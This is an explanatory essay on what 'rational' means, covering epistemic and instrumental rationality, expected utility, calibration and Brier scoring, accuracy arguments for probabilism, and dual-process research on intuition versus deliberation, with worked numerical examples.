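# Rationality as accurate belief and effective pursuit of values, and the distinction between terminal and instrumental values

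## Two meanings of the word "rational"

The word "rational" describes good thinking and good choices, but philosophers, economists and psychologists do not all use it in the same sense. In one sense, a rational person is slow, careful and unemotional, and works through problems step by step. In the other, a rational person thinks in ways that reliably produce accurate beliefs and bring about what that person values, whether the thinking is fast or slow, emotional or unemotional.

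The two senses often apply to the same people. An accountant who checks every figure twice will probably count as rational in both. But a chess master who sees the right move at a glance is rational only in the second sense, and a committee that deliberates for a year and reaches a foolish decision is rational only in the first. A manner of thinking can be described without mentioning any goal, but effectiveness can only be measured against one, so anyone who adopts the second sense has to say where goals come from and whether a goal can itself be irrational.

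### The everyday meaning

Ordinary usage leans toward the first sense. In *Folk standards of sound judgment* (2020), Grossmann, Eibach and colleagues asked people to describe a rational person and a reasonable person. People associated the rational person with logic, analytical skill and the suppression of emotion, and described the reasonable person as honest, kind and fair. In *The Reasonable, the Rational, and the Good* (2025), Grossmann, Kachhiyapatel and colleagues had people in the United States and Canada rate both characters on 28 traits. Raters saw the rational person as more analytical, logical and objective, but saw both as people who deliberate.

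Deliberation here means slow, effortful, step-by-step thinking that takes up working memory, the small store of information the mind holds while working on something. Its usual opposite is intuition, a fast judgment reached without conscious steps. *Humans and LLMs rate deliberation as superior to intuition* (De Neys and Raoelison, 2025) examines how much people admire one over the other in 13 studies. Participants read six short descriptions of people facing complex reasoning problems. Three of these people followed their intuition and spent little time or effort, while the other three reflected deeply and spent a lot of both. For each style, one person was described as very accurate in the past, one as very inaccurate, and one with no mention of past accuracy. Participants then rated each person from 0 to 10 on how good they were at reasoning, how smart they were, and how far the participant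 would follow their advice. The three ratings were so closely correlated that De Neys and Raoelison averaged them.

The 239 participants in the first study preferred the slow thinker whatever they read about accuracy. The gap was widest, at about 1.6 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely scores typically spread), when they had no track record to go on. A track record narrowed the gap, but the smallest difference in that study was still about half a standard deviation. Six further studies tested other explanations. Participants might have taken "very high" accuracy to mean a somewhat higher figure for the careful thinker, so one version gave both accurate thinkers the same score, 95 percent. Another version explained that the intuitive thinker did not *need* to spend much time, in case participants had assumed this person was lazy. The team also tested French and Indian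 participants. The preference was sometimes smaller, at the lowest about a quarter of a standard deviation, but it never disappeared or reversed.

At the end of one study, participants could also bet on which of four people would solve a reasoning problem, with a £1 bonus if their choice succeeded. The accurate deliberator and the accurate intuitive thinker had the same "very high" record, so the stated facts favored neither. Yet 76.8 percent bet on the deliberator and 21.6 percent on the intuitive thinker. Even among participants who had just ranked the intuitive thinker as more intelligent, fewer than half bet on the intuitive thinker.

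De Neys and Raoelison found that people favor slow thinking even when they have little time to think about it. The preference held when raters had deadlines of 12 seconds and then of 6. It also held in the hardest version, where participants had 5.5 seconds to read and rate each description while remembering a pattern of five crosses on a four-by-four grid, and then rated the same description again without time pressure. When the descriptions in that version gave no information about accuracy, the slow thinker was rated 1.89 points higher under pressure and 2.80 points higher after free reflection. Given the same descriptions, ChatGPT 3.5 and ChatGPT 4 produced average ratings within about 0.6 points of the human ones, probably because the belief is common in their training text.

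Participants in these studies did not rate how "rational" anyone was. The connection to rationality comes from a separate finding that people picture a rational person as analytical and logical. The problems were also complex, and few people would admire someone who needs a long time to add 5 and 5. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, found that people favor intuition when authenticity matters. In an interview with Dolan (2025), in *Humans and AI both rate deliberate thinkers as smarter than intuitive ones*, De Neys said that the studies measure beliefs about good thinking, not which style works better, and that on some classic reasoning problems the best reasoners often reach the right answer intuitively.

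Still, the equal-accuracy comparison suggests that people give credit for effort beyond the results it brings. If only accuracy mattered, two thinkers with identical records should get the same rating, or the faster one should perhaps get a higher rating for saving time. Raters might instead favor the careful thinker because they expect that thinker's record to hold up better on new and harder problems, and the descriptions do not rule this out.

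### Rationality as what works

In *What Do We Mean By “Rationality”?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009), founder of the online forum LessWrong, states the rival meaning in two definitions. Epistemic rationality is "systematically improving the accuracy of your beliefs", and instrumental rationality is "systematically achieving your values". Beliefs are accurate to the extent that they are close to the truth. Someone who believes in a bookcase that is not there has an inaccurate map of the room, and will find out when they go to fetch a book. Instrumental rationality means choosing actions that lead to outcomes one ranks higher. Both definitions cover hunches, perceptions and emotions, so acting like the unemotional Mr. Spock of *Star Trek* does not in itself make a person more rational.

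Yudkowsky sometimes calls instrumental rationality "winning", but winning in this sense need not come at anyone's expense, because a person's values can include the welfare of others. Popular usage is narrower. Participants in research by Grossmann and colleagues expected a rational person to search through the alternatives and pick the best, which is close to Yudkowsky's idea. But they also expected rational people to give less than reasonable ones when dividing $10 with an anonymous stranger. On Yudkowsky's definition, a player who cares about the stranger and gives away half can be as rational as one who cares only about money and keeps it all.

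Yudkowsky partly concedes that he has just decided to use the word "rational" in an unusual way, and invites readers to replace it with the nonsense word "foozal" and see whether anything is lost. On his account, the word is for stating general facts about ways of thinking and their results, such as that a certain habit of weighing evidence tends to produce true beliefs. Calling it rational to eat vegetables, by contrast, adds little to calling it useful.

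That is why "systematically" belongs in both definitions, as an experiment described in Herbert Simon's *From substantive to procedural rationality* (1976) illustrates. A subject watches a random sequence of two symbols, 70 percent X and 30 percent O, and earns a reward for each symbol predicted correctly. Someone who always predicts X will be right 70 percent of the time, but subjects almost never do this. They look for a pattern that does not exist and guess X about 70 percent of the time and O about 30 percent, so they are right on only 58 percent of trials (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3).

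Suppose that on one trial the pattern-seeker predicts O and an O appears. The pattern-seeker was right and the person who always predicts X was wrong, but the pattern-seeker's method is still not worth copying, because it is right less often over many trials. The correct guess was lucky, not rational, and predicting X was not irrational just because it missed this time. For the same reason, winning the lottery does not make someone more rational, however many of their goals the money achieves, because it does not improve how they think.

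Not everyone accepts that a good tendency is enough. In *Rationality Disputes*, a survey of the debate, Rysiew (2008) reports that most epistemologists (philosophers who study knowledge and belief) tie rational belief to the pursuit of truth but disagree about how. Internalists require that believers have some understanding of why their beliefs are likely to be true. Without this requirement, they say, a theory treats people like thermometers, which register the temperature reliably but understand nothing. Externalists answer that evidence and reflection matter only so far as they make beliefs more likely to be true. The effectiveness view is externalist on this point, though it can accommodate part of the internalist objection. A person who follows a reliable hunch without knowing why it is reliable will not notice when circumstances change and the hunch stops working, so some understanding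 of one's own methods is worth having for the sake of effectiveness alone.

### A small decision under uncertainty

Decision theory, the mathematical study of choice, uses four concepts to turn "achieving one's values" into something that can be calculated. A credence is how strongly someone believes a claim, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. A preference is the ranking of one outcome above another. A utility is a number that represents how highly the person choosing ranks an outcome. The expected utility of an action is the average utility of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

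Suppose someone leaving the house has a credence of 0.4 that it will rain. Carrying an umbrella is a mild nuisance, so taking one is worth 7 to them whether or not it rains. Going without is worth 10 if the day stays dry and 0 if it rains.

| | Rain (0.4) | Dry (0.6) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry the umbrella | 7 | 7 | 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 7 = 7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 10 | 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

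Carrying the umbrella has an expected utility of 7, against 6 for leaving it behind. Carrying it is not a mistake even though it won't be needed on six days out of ten. Over a hundred days with the same odds, carrying it every day yields about 700 units of utility, compared with about 600 for leaving it behind.

The decision depends on how strongly the person prefers one outcome to another, as well as on how they rank them. Some people who rank a free-handed dry walk first, an umbrella second and a soaking third should carry the umbrella, while others with the same ranking should not. The figure of 7 means that this person would be indifferent between carrying the umbrella and going without it if the chance of rain were exactly 0.3, because 0.7 × 10 is also 7. They should carry it if rain is more likely than that and leave it if rain is less likely.

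The example also shows what each of Yudkowsky's two definitions covers. Epistemic rationality applies to the 0.4. If it rains on most mornings that look like this one, the figure is too low and the person's way of forecasting is at fault. Instrumental rationality applies to the choice the person makes given the 0.4. The values of 7, 10 and 0 are up to the chooser. Someone who hates carrying things might value the umbrella at 5 and leave it at home without making any error.

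It also doesn't matter how the person makes the choice. They may calculate on paper, or they may look at the sky and take the umbrella out of habit. If the habit picks the better option as reliably as the calculation does, it is just as rational in the second sense.

### Where the second meaning comes from

The idea that reasoning about action starts from a goal is ancient. Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that people deliberate about means, not ends. A doctor, for example, takes the goal of healing for granted and considers how to achieve it. In the eighteenth century, David Hume made the stronger claim that reason by itself never supplies an ultimate goal.

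Judging single beliefs by the habits behind them goes back at least to 1926 work by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey, which Tang (2025) reconstructs in *Ramsey's Reliabilism*. Ramsey thought that always having true opinions and being certain of them was an ideal suited to God. Human beings think by general habits, so for them he asked which habits are best to have. In his example, a person sees a yellow toadstool and concludes that it is unwholesome. Ramsey held that the person's confidence should, as a rule, equal the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. An opinion taken alone is only true or false, and whether it is reasonable depends on whether the habit that produced it leads to the truth. Tang points out that this anticipates by half a century the philosopher Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process.

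Simon (1976) explained that economists and psychologists often misunderstand each other because they use "rational" in different senses. Economists called behavior rational when it suits the achievement of given goals within given conditions and constraints, which Simon named substantive rationality. For example, the cheapest diet that meets fixed nutritional requirements depends on the prices and contents of the foods, not on the shopper's psychology. Psychologists usually meant what Simon called procedural rationality, the property of behavior that results from appropriate deliberation, and they tended to call behavior irrational when it came from impulse without enough thought. *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought* (Simon, 1978) added the loose dictionary sense, in which "rational" means little more than sensible or not absurd, and nearly all human behavior is largely rational.

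Simon's use of "procedural rationality" is closer to effectiveness than to the everyday picture of the careful thinker, which the term may suggest. In the travelling-salesman problem, the goal is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. A best route always exists, but with many cities there are too many possible routes for any computer to check. Simon concluded that a useful theory of rationality for such problems looks for efficient procedures that find good routes. Whether a procedure is appropriate therefore depends on how good its results are for the effort spent. The effectiveness view likewise evaluates ways of thinking, as the psychologists did, by how well they serve a goal, as the economists did.

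That view consists of three claims, each open to challenge. The first is that ways of thinking are rational to the extent that they tend to produce accurate beliefs and achieve what the thinker values, so slowness and calm matter only as far as they help. The second is that this standard does not apply to ultimate goals, the things a person wants for their own sake, just as no calculation about the umbrella could show that staying dry is worth wanting. The third is that the only requirement on ultimate goals is that they be consistent with one another. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea has no ranking for utilities to represent, and no drink is the best choice by their own preferences. A person can accept one of these claims without accepting the others. They can judge methods by their effectiveness and still think that some ultimate goals are irrational,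 or agree that goals are beyond criticism but deny that they have to be consistent.

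## How the accuracy of beliefs is measured

Judging ways of thinking by the accuracy of the beliefs they produce requires a way to measure accuracy. This is simple for yes-or-no beliefs, which are either true or false. A credence between 0 and 1 is never exactly right. If it rains, a credence of 0.6 in rain was closer to the truth than one of 0.2, but determining how much closer requires a measure.

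### Calibration

A person is well calibrated if about 70 percent of the claims they give a credence of 0.7 are true, about 20 percent of the claims they give 0.2 are true, and so on. Ramsey recommended calibration when he advised matching one's confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome to the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome.

Good calibration is not enough for accuracy. Suppose it rains on 40 days out of 100. One forecaster gives a 0.4 chance of rain every morning. Another gives 0.7 on 50 mornings, 35 of which are followed by rain, and 0.1 on the other 50, 5 of which are followed by rain. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second forecaster helps people tell days when rain is more likely from days when it is less likely. The person in the umbrella example, who should carry an umbrella whenever the chance of rain is above 0.3, would carry it every day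 with the constant forecast and get 700 units of utility. With the varying forecast, they could leave it at home on the 50 drier days and get about 800.

Aiming for calibration can even make credences worse, as the philosopher James Joyce (1998) showed in *A Nonpragmatic Vindication of Probabilism*. Suppose the first two of four claims are true and the others are false. Someone who gives all four a credence of 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, because half of them are true. Someone who gives the true claims 1 and the false ones 0.1 and 0 is almost entirely right, but slightly miscalibrated because the only claim they gave 0.1 is false. Suppose a third person has strong evidence for the first two claims and gives them 0.9, gives the others 0.5, and then learns that exactly two of the four are true, but not which two. The sensible response is to lower the credences of 0.5 to nearly zero, but the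 way to guarantee perfect calibration is to ignore the evidence and lower the credences of 0.9 to 0.5.

### The Brier score

The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a better measure in 1950, for forecasts such as "a 30 percent chance of rain". A true claim counts as 1 and a false claim as 0, and the score is the square of the difference between that number and the credence. The score for several claims is the sum of their individual scores. A perfect score is 0, and higher scores are worse. If it rains, a credence of 0.6 in rain scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, while a credence of 0.2 scores 0.64. Some authors, including Joyce, use the average instead of the sum, but this doesn't affect which of two people scores better on the same claims.

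The Brier score ranks the cases above in the sensible order. The varying forecaster averages 0.15 a day and the constant one averages 0.24. With Joyce's four claims, the person who gives 0.5 to everything scores 1.00, and the person who is almost entirely right scores 0.01. The person with the strong evidence starts at 0.52 and can lower that to about 0.02 by responding sensibly or raise it to 1.00 by pursuing calibration.

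Squaring the distance gives people no reason to exaggerate. Suppose someone's credence in rain is 0.7. If they announce 0.7, they expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. They expect 0.30 if they announce 1, and 0.25 if they announce 0.5. Lower scores are better, so they do best to announce what they believe. Without the squaring, they would expect 0.42 from announcing 0.7 and still 0.30 from announcing 1, so they would do better to claim to be certain. Statisticians call a scoring rule "strictly proper" if a person always expects their own credence to score best.

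One might object that the Brier score doesn't reflect how near a false claim is to the truth. Copernicus thought that the Earth's orbit was a circle, and Kepler thought it was an ellipse. Strictly speaking, both were wrong, because the pull of the Moon and the other planets disturbs the orbit slightly. If they were equally confident, those two beliefs get the same score. Joyce answers that Kepler's beliefs as a whole would score better, because his belief about the orbit supported many other true beliefs, such as that the average distance from the Earth to the Sun differs between seasons.

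### The accuracy argument for consistent credences

Credences are consistent if they obey the laws of probability. No credence can be below 0, a claim that must be true has a credence of 1, and the credence that either of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. A person's credences in rain and in no rain should therefore add up to 1.

An older defense of these laws appeals to betting. Someone with a credence of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain would pay 70 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and 50 cents for a ticket worth $1 if it does not. They would then spend $1.20 for a guaranteed $1. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. Joyce objected that this gives only a practical reason for consistency, because a loss of 20 cents does not show what is wrong with the credences as beliefs about the weather, and he offered an argument based on accuracy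 instead.

| Credence in rain, in no rain | Brier score if it rains | Brier score if it stays dry |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.5 | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 0.6, 0.4 | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

The consistent pair is more accurate whether or not it rains. Each pair can be plotted as a point on a graph, with the credence in rain on the horizontal axis and the credence in no rain on the vertical axis. The truth is at (1, 0) if it rains and at (0, 1) if it does not, and the consistent pairs form the straight line between those two points. A pair's Brier score is its squared distance from the truth. The nearest point on the line to (0.7, 0.5) is (0.6, 0.4), and the shortest path there meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either end of the line is therefore 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 greater from (0.7, 0.5) than from (0.6, 0.4),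 which is the difference in both columns of the table.

Credences that add up to too little have the same defect. In Joyce's own example, 0.7 and 0.3 are sure to score better than 0.6 and 0.2. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti had already proved the general result for squared distances, and Joyce extended it to every measure of inaccuracy that meets six conditions. The full argument, known as the accuracy-dominance argument, has four premises:

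1. People should aim for accurate credences.
2. The Brier score, or another measure that resembles it in the right ways, measures how inaccurate credences are.
3. For any inconsistent credences, there are consistent ones that score better however the world turns out. Consistent credences have no such rival.
4. It is irrational to hold credences if some alternative is certain to be more accurate.

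It follows that inconsistent credences are irrational. The third premise is mathematical. Its second half holds for strictly proper rules because people with consistent credences expect their own credences to score best. They could not expect this if other credences scored better in every case. The other premises are open to dispute.

Joyce treats accuracy as one virtue of beliefs among several, alongside simplicity and good justification. In *Accuracy and the credence-belief connection* (2015), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew assumes something stronger, that accuracy is the only fundamental source of value in a credence. Critics reply that credences should also fit the evidence. If a reliable forecast puts the chance of rain at 70 percent, moving from credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain to 0.6 and 0.4 guarantees a better score, but the evidence supports 0.7 and 0.3. Those credences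 score 0.18 if it rains and 0.98 if it does not, where lower is better, so they do worse than the original pair if it stays dry. The argument still shows that the original pair is defective, but choosing the right replacement requires further principles about evidence. Pettigrew and others have tried to derive these from accuracy as well. Christopher Meacham has objected that the derivations rely on different rules of choice, which may conflict. Someone who doubts that truth is worth having for its own sake can still accept that credences should be consistent if accuracy is the aim.

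Another objection concerns the words "however the world turns out". Dethier (2022) argues that considerations of truth alone cannot justify leaving out logically impossible cases. If it could both rain and not rain, the inconsistent pair would score 0.34 and the consistent pair 0.52. Most people will be happy to leave that case out, but presumably because they have no evidence that it could happen, so the argument depends on evidence as well as accuracy.

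### The choice of scoring rule

The most serious dispute is over the second premise. If the measure is plain distance instead of squared distance, the example above fails, because both pairs score 0.8 if it rains and 1.2 if it does not. With more claims the result can reverse, as in a case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences*, where exactly one of three tickets will win a lottery. Giving each ticket a credence of 1/3 is consistent, and by plain distance it scores 2/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 4/3. Giving each ticket 0 is inconsistent, since one of them has to win, yet it scores only 1. The Brier score reverses this order, giving 2/3 for the consistent credences and 1 for the inconsistent ones. Defenders of the argument therefore need a reason to reject plain distance that does not already assume that credences should be consistent.

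One of Joyce's six conditions requires that if two different sets of credences are equally inaccurate, the set halfway between them is more accurate than either. Joyce defended this condition on the grounds that "extremism in the pursuit of accuracy is no virtue". If a change in one's credences does not improve accuracy, he argued, a further change of the same size in the same direction should not improve it either. But Maher (2002), in *Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*, pointed out that this reasoning supports only a weaker condition, that the halfway set is no less accurate. Plain distance meets the weaker condition, and the argument for consistency fails when inaccuracy is measured that way.

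Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew later proposed conditions that only the Brier score satisfies. However, one condition requires inaccuracy to depend on straight-line distance, and they gave no reason for choosing that distance over the plain sum.

Joyce later argued that any consistent credences could be the right ones to have. Someone who knows that a three-ticket lottery is fair should give each ticket a credence of 1/3, so a measure must be bad if giving every ticket 0 is sure to score better. Alan Hájek objected that this argument covers only claims that can have chances, which may exclude claims about mathematics or ethics.

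J. Robert G. Williams and Pettigrew give a more persuasive reason, using Ramsey's toadstools. Suppose someone has to give the same credence, c, to each of three claims, two of which are true. Ramsey's view implies that the best credence is 2/3, the proportion that are true. The Brier score gives the same result, since 2 × (1 − c)² + c² is lowest when c is 2/3. Plain distance gives a total of 2 × (1 − c) + c, or 2 − c, which is lowest when c is 1. Someone who judged accuracy by plain distance should therefore be certain that every yellow toadstool is unwholesome as soon as more than half of them are. Williams and Pettigrew proved that a measure must be strictly proper if it always makes the proportion of true claims the best credence in such cases, changes smoothly and adds up the scores of single claims. A defender of plain distance can reject the requirement about proportions, but then has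 to accept that certainty is best in the toadstool case.

### Consistent and wrong

The accuracy argument compares inconsistent credences with particular consistent ones close to them, so it does not show that a consistent person is always more accurate than an inconsistent one. *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig, 2016) illustrates this with beliefs about whether HIV causes AIDS. One person is 99 percent sure that it does not and 1 percent sure that it does. Another is 99.9 percent sure that it does and 1 percent sure that it does not, which adds up to 100.9 percent. Since HIV does cause AIDS, their Brier scores are as follows.

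| | HIV causes AIDS | HIV does not cause AIDS | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.9602 |
| Inconsistent | 0.999 | 0.01 | 0.000101 |
| Inconsistent pair, corrected | 0.9945 | 0.0055 | 0.0000605 |

The consistent person's score is close to 2, the worst possible for two such claims, and about 19,000 times the inconsistent person's score. The bottom row shows that the mathematics behind the accuracy argument still holds, since subtracting 0.0045 from each of the inconsistent credences makes them consistent and slightly more accurate. But this improves the score by only 0.00004, whereas the consistent person could improve theirs by almost 2 by learning the facts. Arkes and colleagues add that South Africa's government under Thabo Mbeki held a similar belief, which delayed treatment with antiretroviral drugs and led to an estimated 330,000 deaths.

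Psychologists often call accuracy "correspondence", meaning the fit between a judgment and the facts, and contrast it with "coherence", the fit of judgments with one another. In *Theories of truth as assessment criteria in judgment and decision making*, Dunwoody (2009) describes how the choice between these standards affects conclusions about human ability. People often neglect base rates, meaning how common something is to begin with, in word problems that test them against the laws of probability. Dunwoody, Goodie and Mahan instead had people predict events in a simulated environment, where they could learn from experience how useful the base rate was. People's choices followed the base rate 69 percent of the time when relying on it gave 10 percent more correct predictions than another clue, and 26 percent of the time when it gave 10 percent fewer. So people who might fail the word problems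 can still learn how much weight to give base rates when accuracy is rewarded.

### A survey of economists

Even if consistency does not guarantee accuracy, the two might still tend to go together. In *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*, Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) tested for a link among 133 people, 123 of them economists, at the 2006 meeting of the American Economic Association. The interviewer approached men who looked at least 40 and asked them about prostate cancer and the PSA test, a blood test doctors use to screen for it.

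To measure consistency, Berg and colleagues had an interviewer tell respondents that among men in their 50s without symptoms, 5 percent test positive for prostate cancer and 2.5 percent have it. The interviewer then asked how likely a man who tests positive is to have the cancer, and how likely a man with the cancer is to test positive. To be consistent, the first answer must be half the second, whether or not either is accurate. Out of 1,000 such men, 50 test positive and 25 have the cancer. If 17 are in both groups, the answers are 17/50, or 34 percent, and 17/25, or 68 percent, which match the published estimates. If only 10 are in both groups, the answers are 20 and 40 percent, which are inaccurate but just as consistent. To measure accuracy, the study used separate questions about an American man's lifetime risk of being diagnosed with prostate cancer (17.7 percent in published figures)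 and of dying from it (2.8 percent).

Consistent respondents were no more accurate than inconsistent ones. The correlation between inconsistency and inaccuracy was −0.04, practically zero. The 24 men whose answers were perfectly consistent had an average inaccuracy of 1.26 on a logarithmic scale, or an error of a factor of about 3.5. The others averaged 0.90, a factor of about 2.5. The two least accurate men in the sample were both perfectly consistent. Inconsistency also did not predict who had taken the PSA test, which depended more on doctors' advice.

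These results do not show that consistency makes people less accurate. The difference between 1.26 and 0.90 is not statistically significant at the usual threshold, and the consistent group was small. A sample of this size would almost always detect a correlation of one third but could easily miss a weaker one. The survey also tested consistency on a single pair of answers and accuracy on different questions. It therefore has no bearing on the accuracy argument, which concerns what happens when one person's inconsistent credences are corrected.

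Other evidence suggests that consistency and accuracy do go together. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers and colleagues (2017) gave laboratory tests to "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record of predicting events. On several tests of consistency, they did as well as or better than less accurate forecasters and undergraduates. This may be a fairer comparison for general ability because superforecasters have a long record of accuracy, whereas an economist can apply a rule of probability perfectly and know nothing about prostate cancer.

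### Whether limited thinkers should give up some consistency

People have limited time and memory, and *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* argues that they often have to choose between methods that keep their judgments consistent and methods that make them accurate. Suppose someone has to guess which of two cities is larger. A rule called take-the-best goes through clues, such as whether a city has an airport, starting with the most reliable, and stops at the first one that favors either city. This rule never leads to circular judgments, but the city that does better on the top clue always wins, however badly it does on the rest. A more cautious rule continues until one city is two clues ahead. In the following example, a higher number on a clue suggests a larger city.

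| Clue | City A | City B | City C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most reliable) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

Between C and A, the cautious rule stops after two clues and picks C. Between B and C it needs four clues and picks B, and between A and B it needs all five and picks A. So the rule ranks A above B, B above C, and C above A, which cannot all be true. Yet over many pairs of cities the rule may well be right more often, because one misleading clue cannot decide its answer.

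A similar problem arises for someone who buys cereal every week for an aunt. They could think hard about her tastes once, rely on memory for a few months, and then think again. If the cereal has become smaller and more expensive in the meantime, they may change their mind about what she would prefer even though nothing has changed since the week before. Applying a quick rule every week would avoid this inconsistency but might keep giving the wrong answer. These examples show how consistency and accuracy can conflict, but they do not measure how often this happens or how much accuracy is at stake.

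Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel argue that limited thinkers still have reason to be approximately consistent. On a range of measures, moving inconsistent credences straight toward the nearest consistent ones improves accuracy whatever turns out to be true, even if the person stops partway. For example, someone with credences of 0.7 in rain and 0.5 in no rain could move halfway toward 0.6 and 0.4, reaching 0.65 and 0.45. Their score would fall from 0.34 to 0.325 if it rains and from 0.74 to 0.725 if it does not, and lower scores are better.

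The two positions are compatible because De Bona and Staffel's result is about credences a person already has, while the conflict is between methods of forming credences. The result does not account for the time and effort needed to find the correction. Someone who notices that their credences in rain and no rain add up to 1.2 can fix them in a moment. Noticing the circle of cities shows a person only that at least one of the three judgments is false, and they must learn more about the cities to find out which.

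## Whether slow and careful thought is more rational

If thinking is rational to the extent that it works, slow thinking is more rational than fast thinking only where it produces more accurate beliefs or better choices. De Neys and Raoelison found that people admire slow reasoners even when fast ones have equally good records, but whether slow reasoners deserve the admiration depends on their results. Psychologists have tested whether slow thinking gets better results by rushing people, distracting them, telling them to take their time and making them explain their choices.

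### Two types of thinking

Most of this research starts from dual-process theory, which divides thinking into two kinds. Evans and Stanovich (2013), in *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, call them Type 1 and Type 2. Type 1 processes, such as recognizing a friend's face, are autonomous, meaning they run by themselves once triggered, and they do not need working memory. Type 2 processes depend on working memory and let people reason about imagined situations, such as what they would do if a plan failed. The two types correspond roughly to intuition and deliberation. *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (Kahneman, 2011) calls them System 1 and System 2, but Evans and Stanovich have dropped those names because the names imply that each type comes from a single system in the brain.

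Type 1 processes are usually fast and Type 2 thinking is usually slow, but speed is not part of the definition. Someone who adds up a restaurant bill quickly and carelessly is still using Type 2 thinking.

In the version of the theory that Evans and Stanovich defend, Type 1 processes supply a default answer, which Type 2 thinking may or may not change. Experiments that Evans and two colleagues published in 1983 show why a change might be needed. Participants had to say whether a conclusion followed from two premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive, some cigarettes are inexpensive, and therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, yet 71 percent of participants accepted the argument. Only 10 percent accepted an argument of the same form that concluded "some millionaires are not rich people". The usual explanation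 is that people sense at once whether a conclusion is believable, and many do not reason any further.

Intuitive (Type 1) processes can give right answers, and deliberate (Type 2) thinking can introduce biases. Evans and Stanovich call the idea that intuition makes the mistakes and deliberation fixes them perhaps the most persistent fallacy about dual-process theories. How well intuition works depends on the environment. In a benign environment, people have had long practice with cues that point to the right answer, and nobody is manipulating those cues. In a hostile environment, useful cues are missing, or somebody has arranged them for their own advantage, as advertisers and supermarket floor planners do.

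Evans and Stanovich also object to calling a type of processing rational or irrational. They argue that only a whole person can be either, while a process such as face recognition can only be efficient or inefficient. The effectiveness view calls ways of thinking rational or irrational, but the disagreement is mostly about wording, because that view also judges a way of thinking by how well it serves the person who uses it.

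### Right the first time

Researchers long assumed that people who solve such problems think of the tempting wrong answer first and then correct it. Bago and De Neys tested this in *Fast logic?* (2017) by asking for two answers to each problem, one immediately and one after as much time as the participant wanted. In half the problems, participants were told the makeup of a large group, such as 995 IT technicians and 5 boxers, and one fact about a randomly chosen member, such as that the person is strong. They then said which the person was more likely to be. The word "strong" suggests a boxer, but "technician" is the better answer unless fewer than one technician in 199 is strong. The other problems were logical arguments like the one about cigarettes.

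Bago and De Neys ran four experiments. In one, they asked people to give their first answer quickly. In another, they set a deadline of three seconds, about how long a separate group had needed to read the question and click a response. In a third, participants remembered a pattern of four dots while answering, to keep working memory busy. The last combined the dots with the deadline. The table gives average results for the problems in which the tempting answer was wrong.

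| First answer | Final answer | Group problems | Logical arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 56.7% | 48.1% |
| Right | Right | 30.0% | 42.3% |
| Wrong | Right | 10.1% | 6.0% |
| Right | Wrong | 3.2% | 3.6% |

More than half of the final answers were wrong. But when a final answer was right, the first answer had usually been right too, in 75 percent of cases for the group problems and 88 percent for the logical arguments. If these immediate correct answers had depended on deliberation, deadlines and dot patterns should have made them less common, but they did not.

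People also gained little from the extra time. Accuracy rose from about 33 to 40 percent on the group problems and from about 46 to 48 percent on the arguments. On the group problems, participants corrected about 15 percent of their wrong first answers and abandoned about 10 percent of their right ones.

Each question had only two options, so some of the correct first answers may have been lucky guesses. Bago and De Neys reply that people were not clicking at random, because over 90 percent of first answers to the group problems were right when the stereotype and the numbers pointed to the same answer. This reply is weaker for the logical arguments. First answers to the difficult ones were right about as often as random guesses would be, and only about a third of participants showed the same pattern on every problem, compared with 60 percent for the group problems.

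Later experiments extended the finding to a harder and more famous problem, in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people say the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents. In *The Smart System 1*, Bago and De Neys (2019) report seven studies in which many of the people who solved this problem after deliberating had already solved it under time pressure and memory load. They suggest that these people used the extra time to check an answer they already had.

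Mental ability also seems to help people more before they deliberate than afterward. In *The smart intuitor*, cognitive capacity had a correlation of 0.44 with correct first answers and only 0.22 with the tendency to correct wrong ones. This does not hold for every kind of problem. In two studies in *Intuition and Deliberation in Fluid Intelligence Tests*, people had to work out the rule behind a grid of shapes. They reached most correct answers by deliberating and correcting a wrong first answer, although over 20 percent of the good reasoners were consistently right on their first answer.

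Practice may explain the difference, since people rarely meet such puzzles outside tests but use numbers all the time. *How cognitive ability and logical intuition evolve during middle and high school* (Petrova, 2026) describes an experiment in which Laura Charbit and colleagues had more than 300 French students answer group problems twice. Twelfth graders gave more correct first answers than seventh graders, and only the twelfth graders improved when they had more time. Charbit and colleagues suggest that rules which first require effort become automatic over years of schooling. If so, many correct intuitions depend on earlier deliberation. But the experiment compared students of different ages and did not follow any student's intuitions over time.

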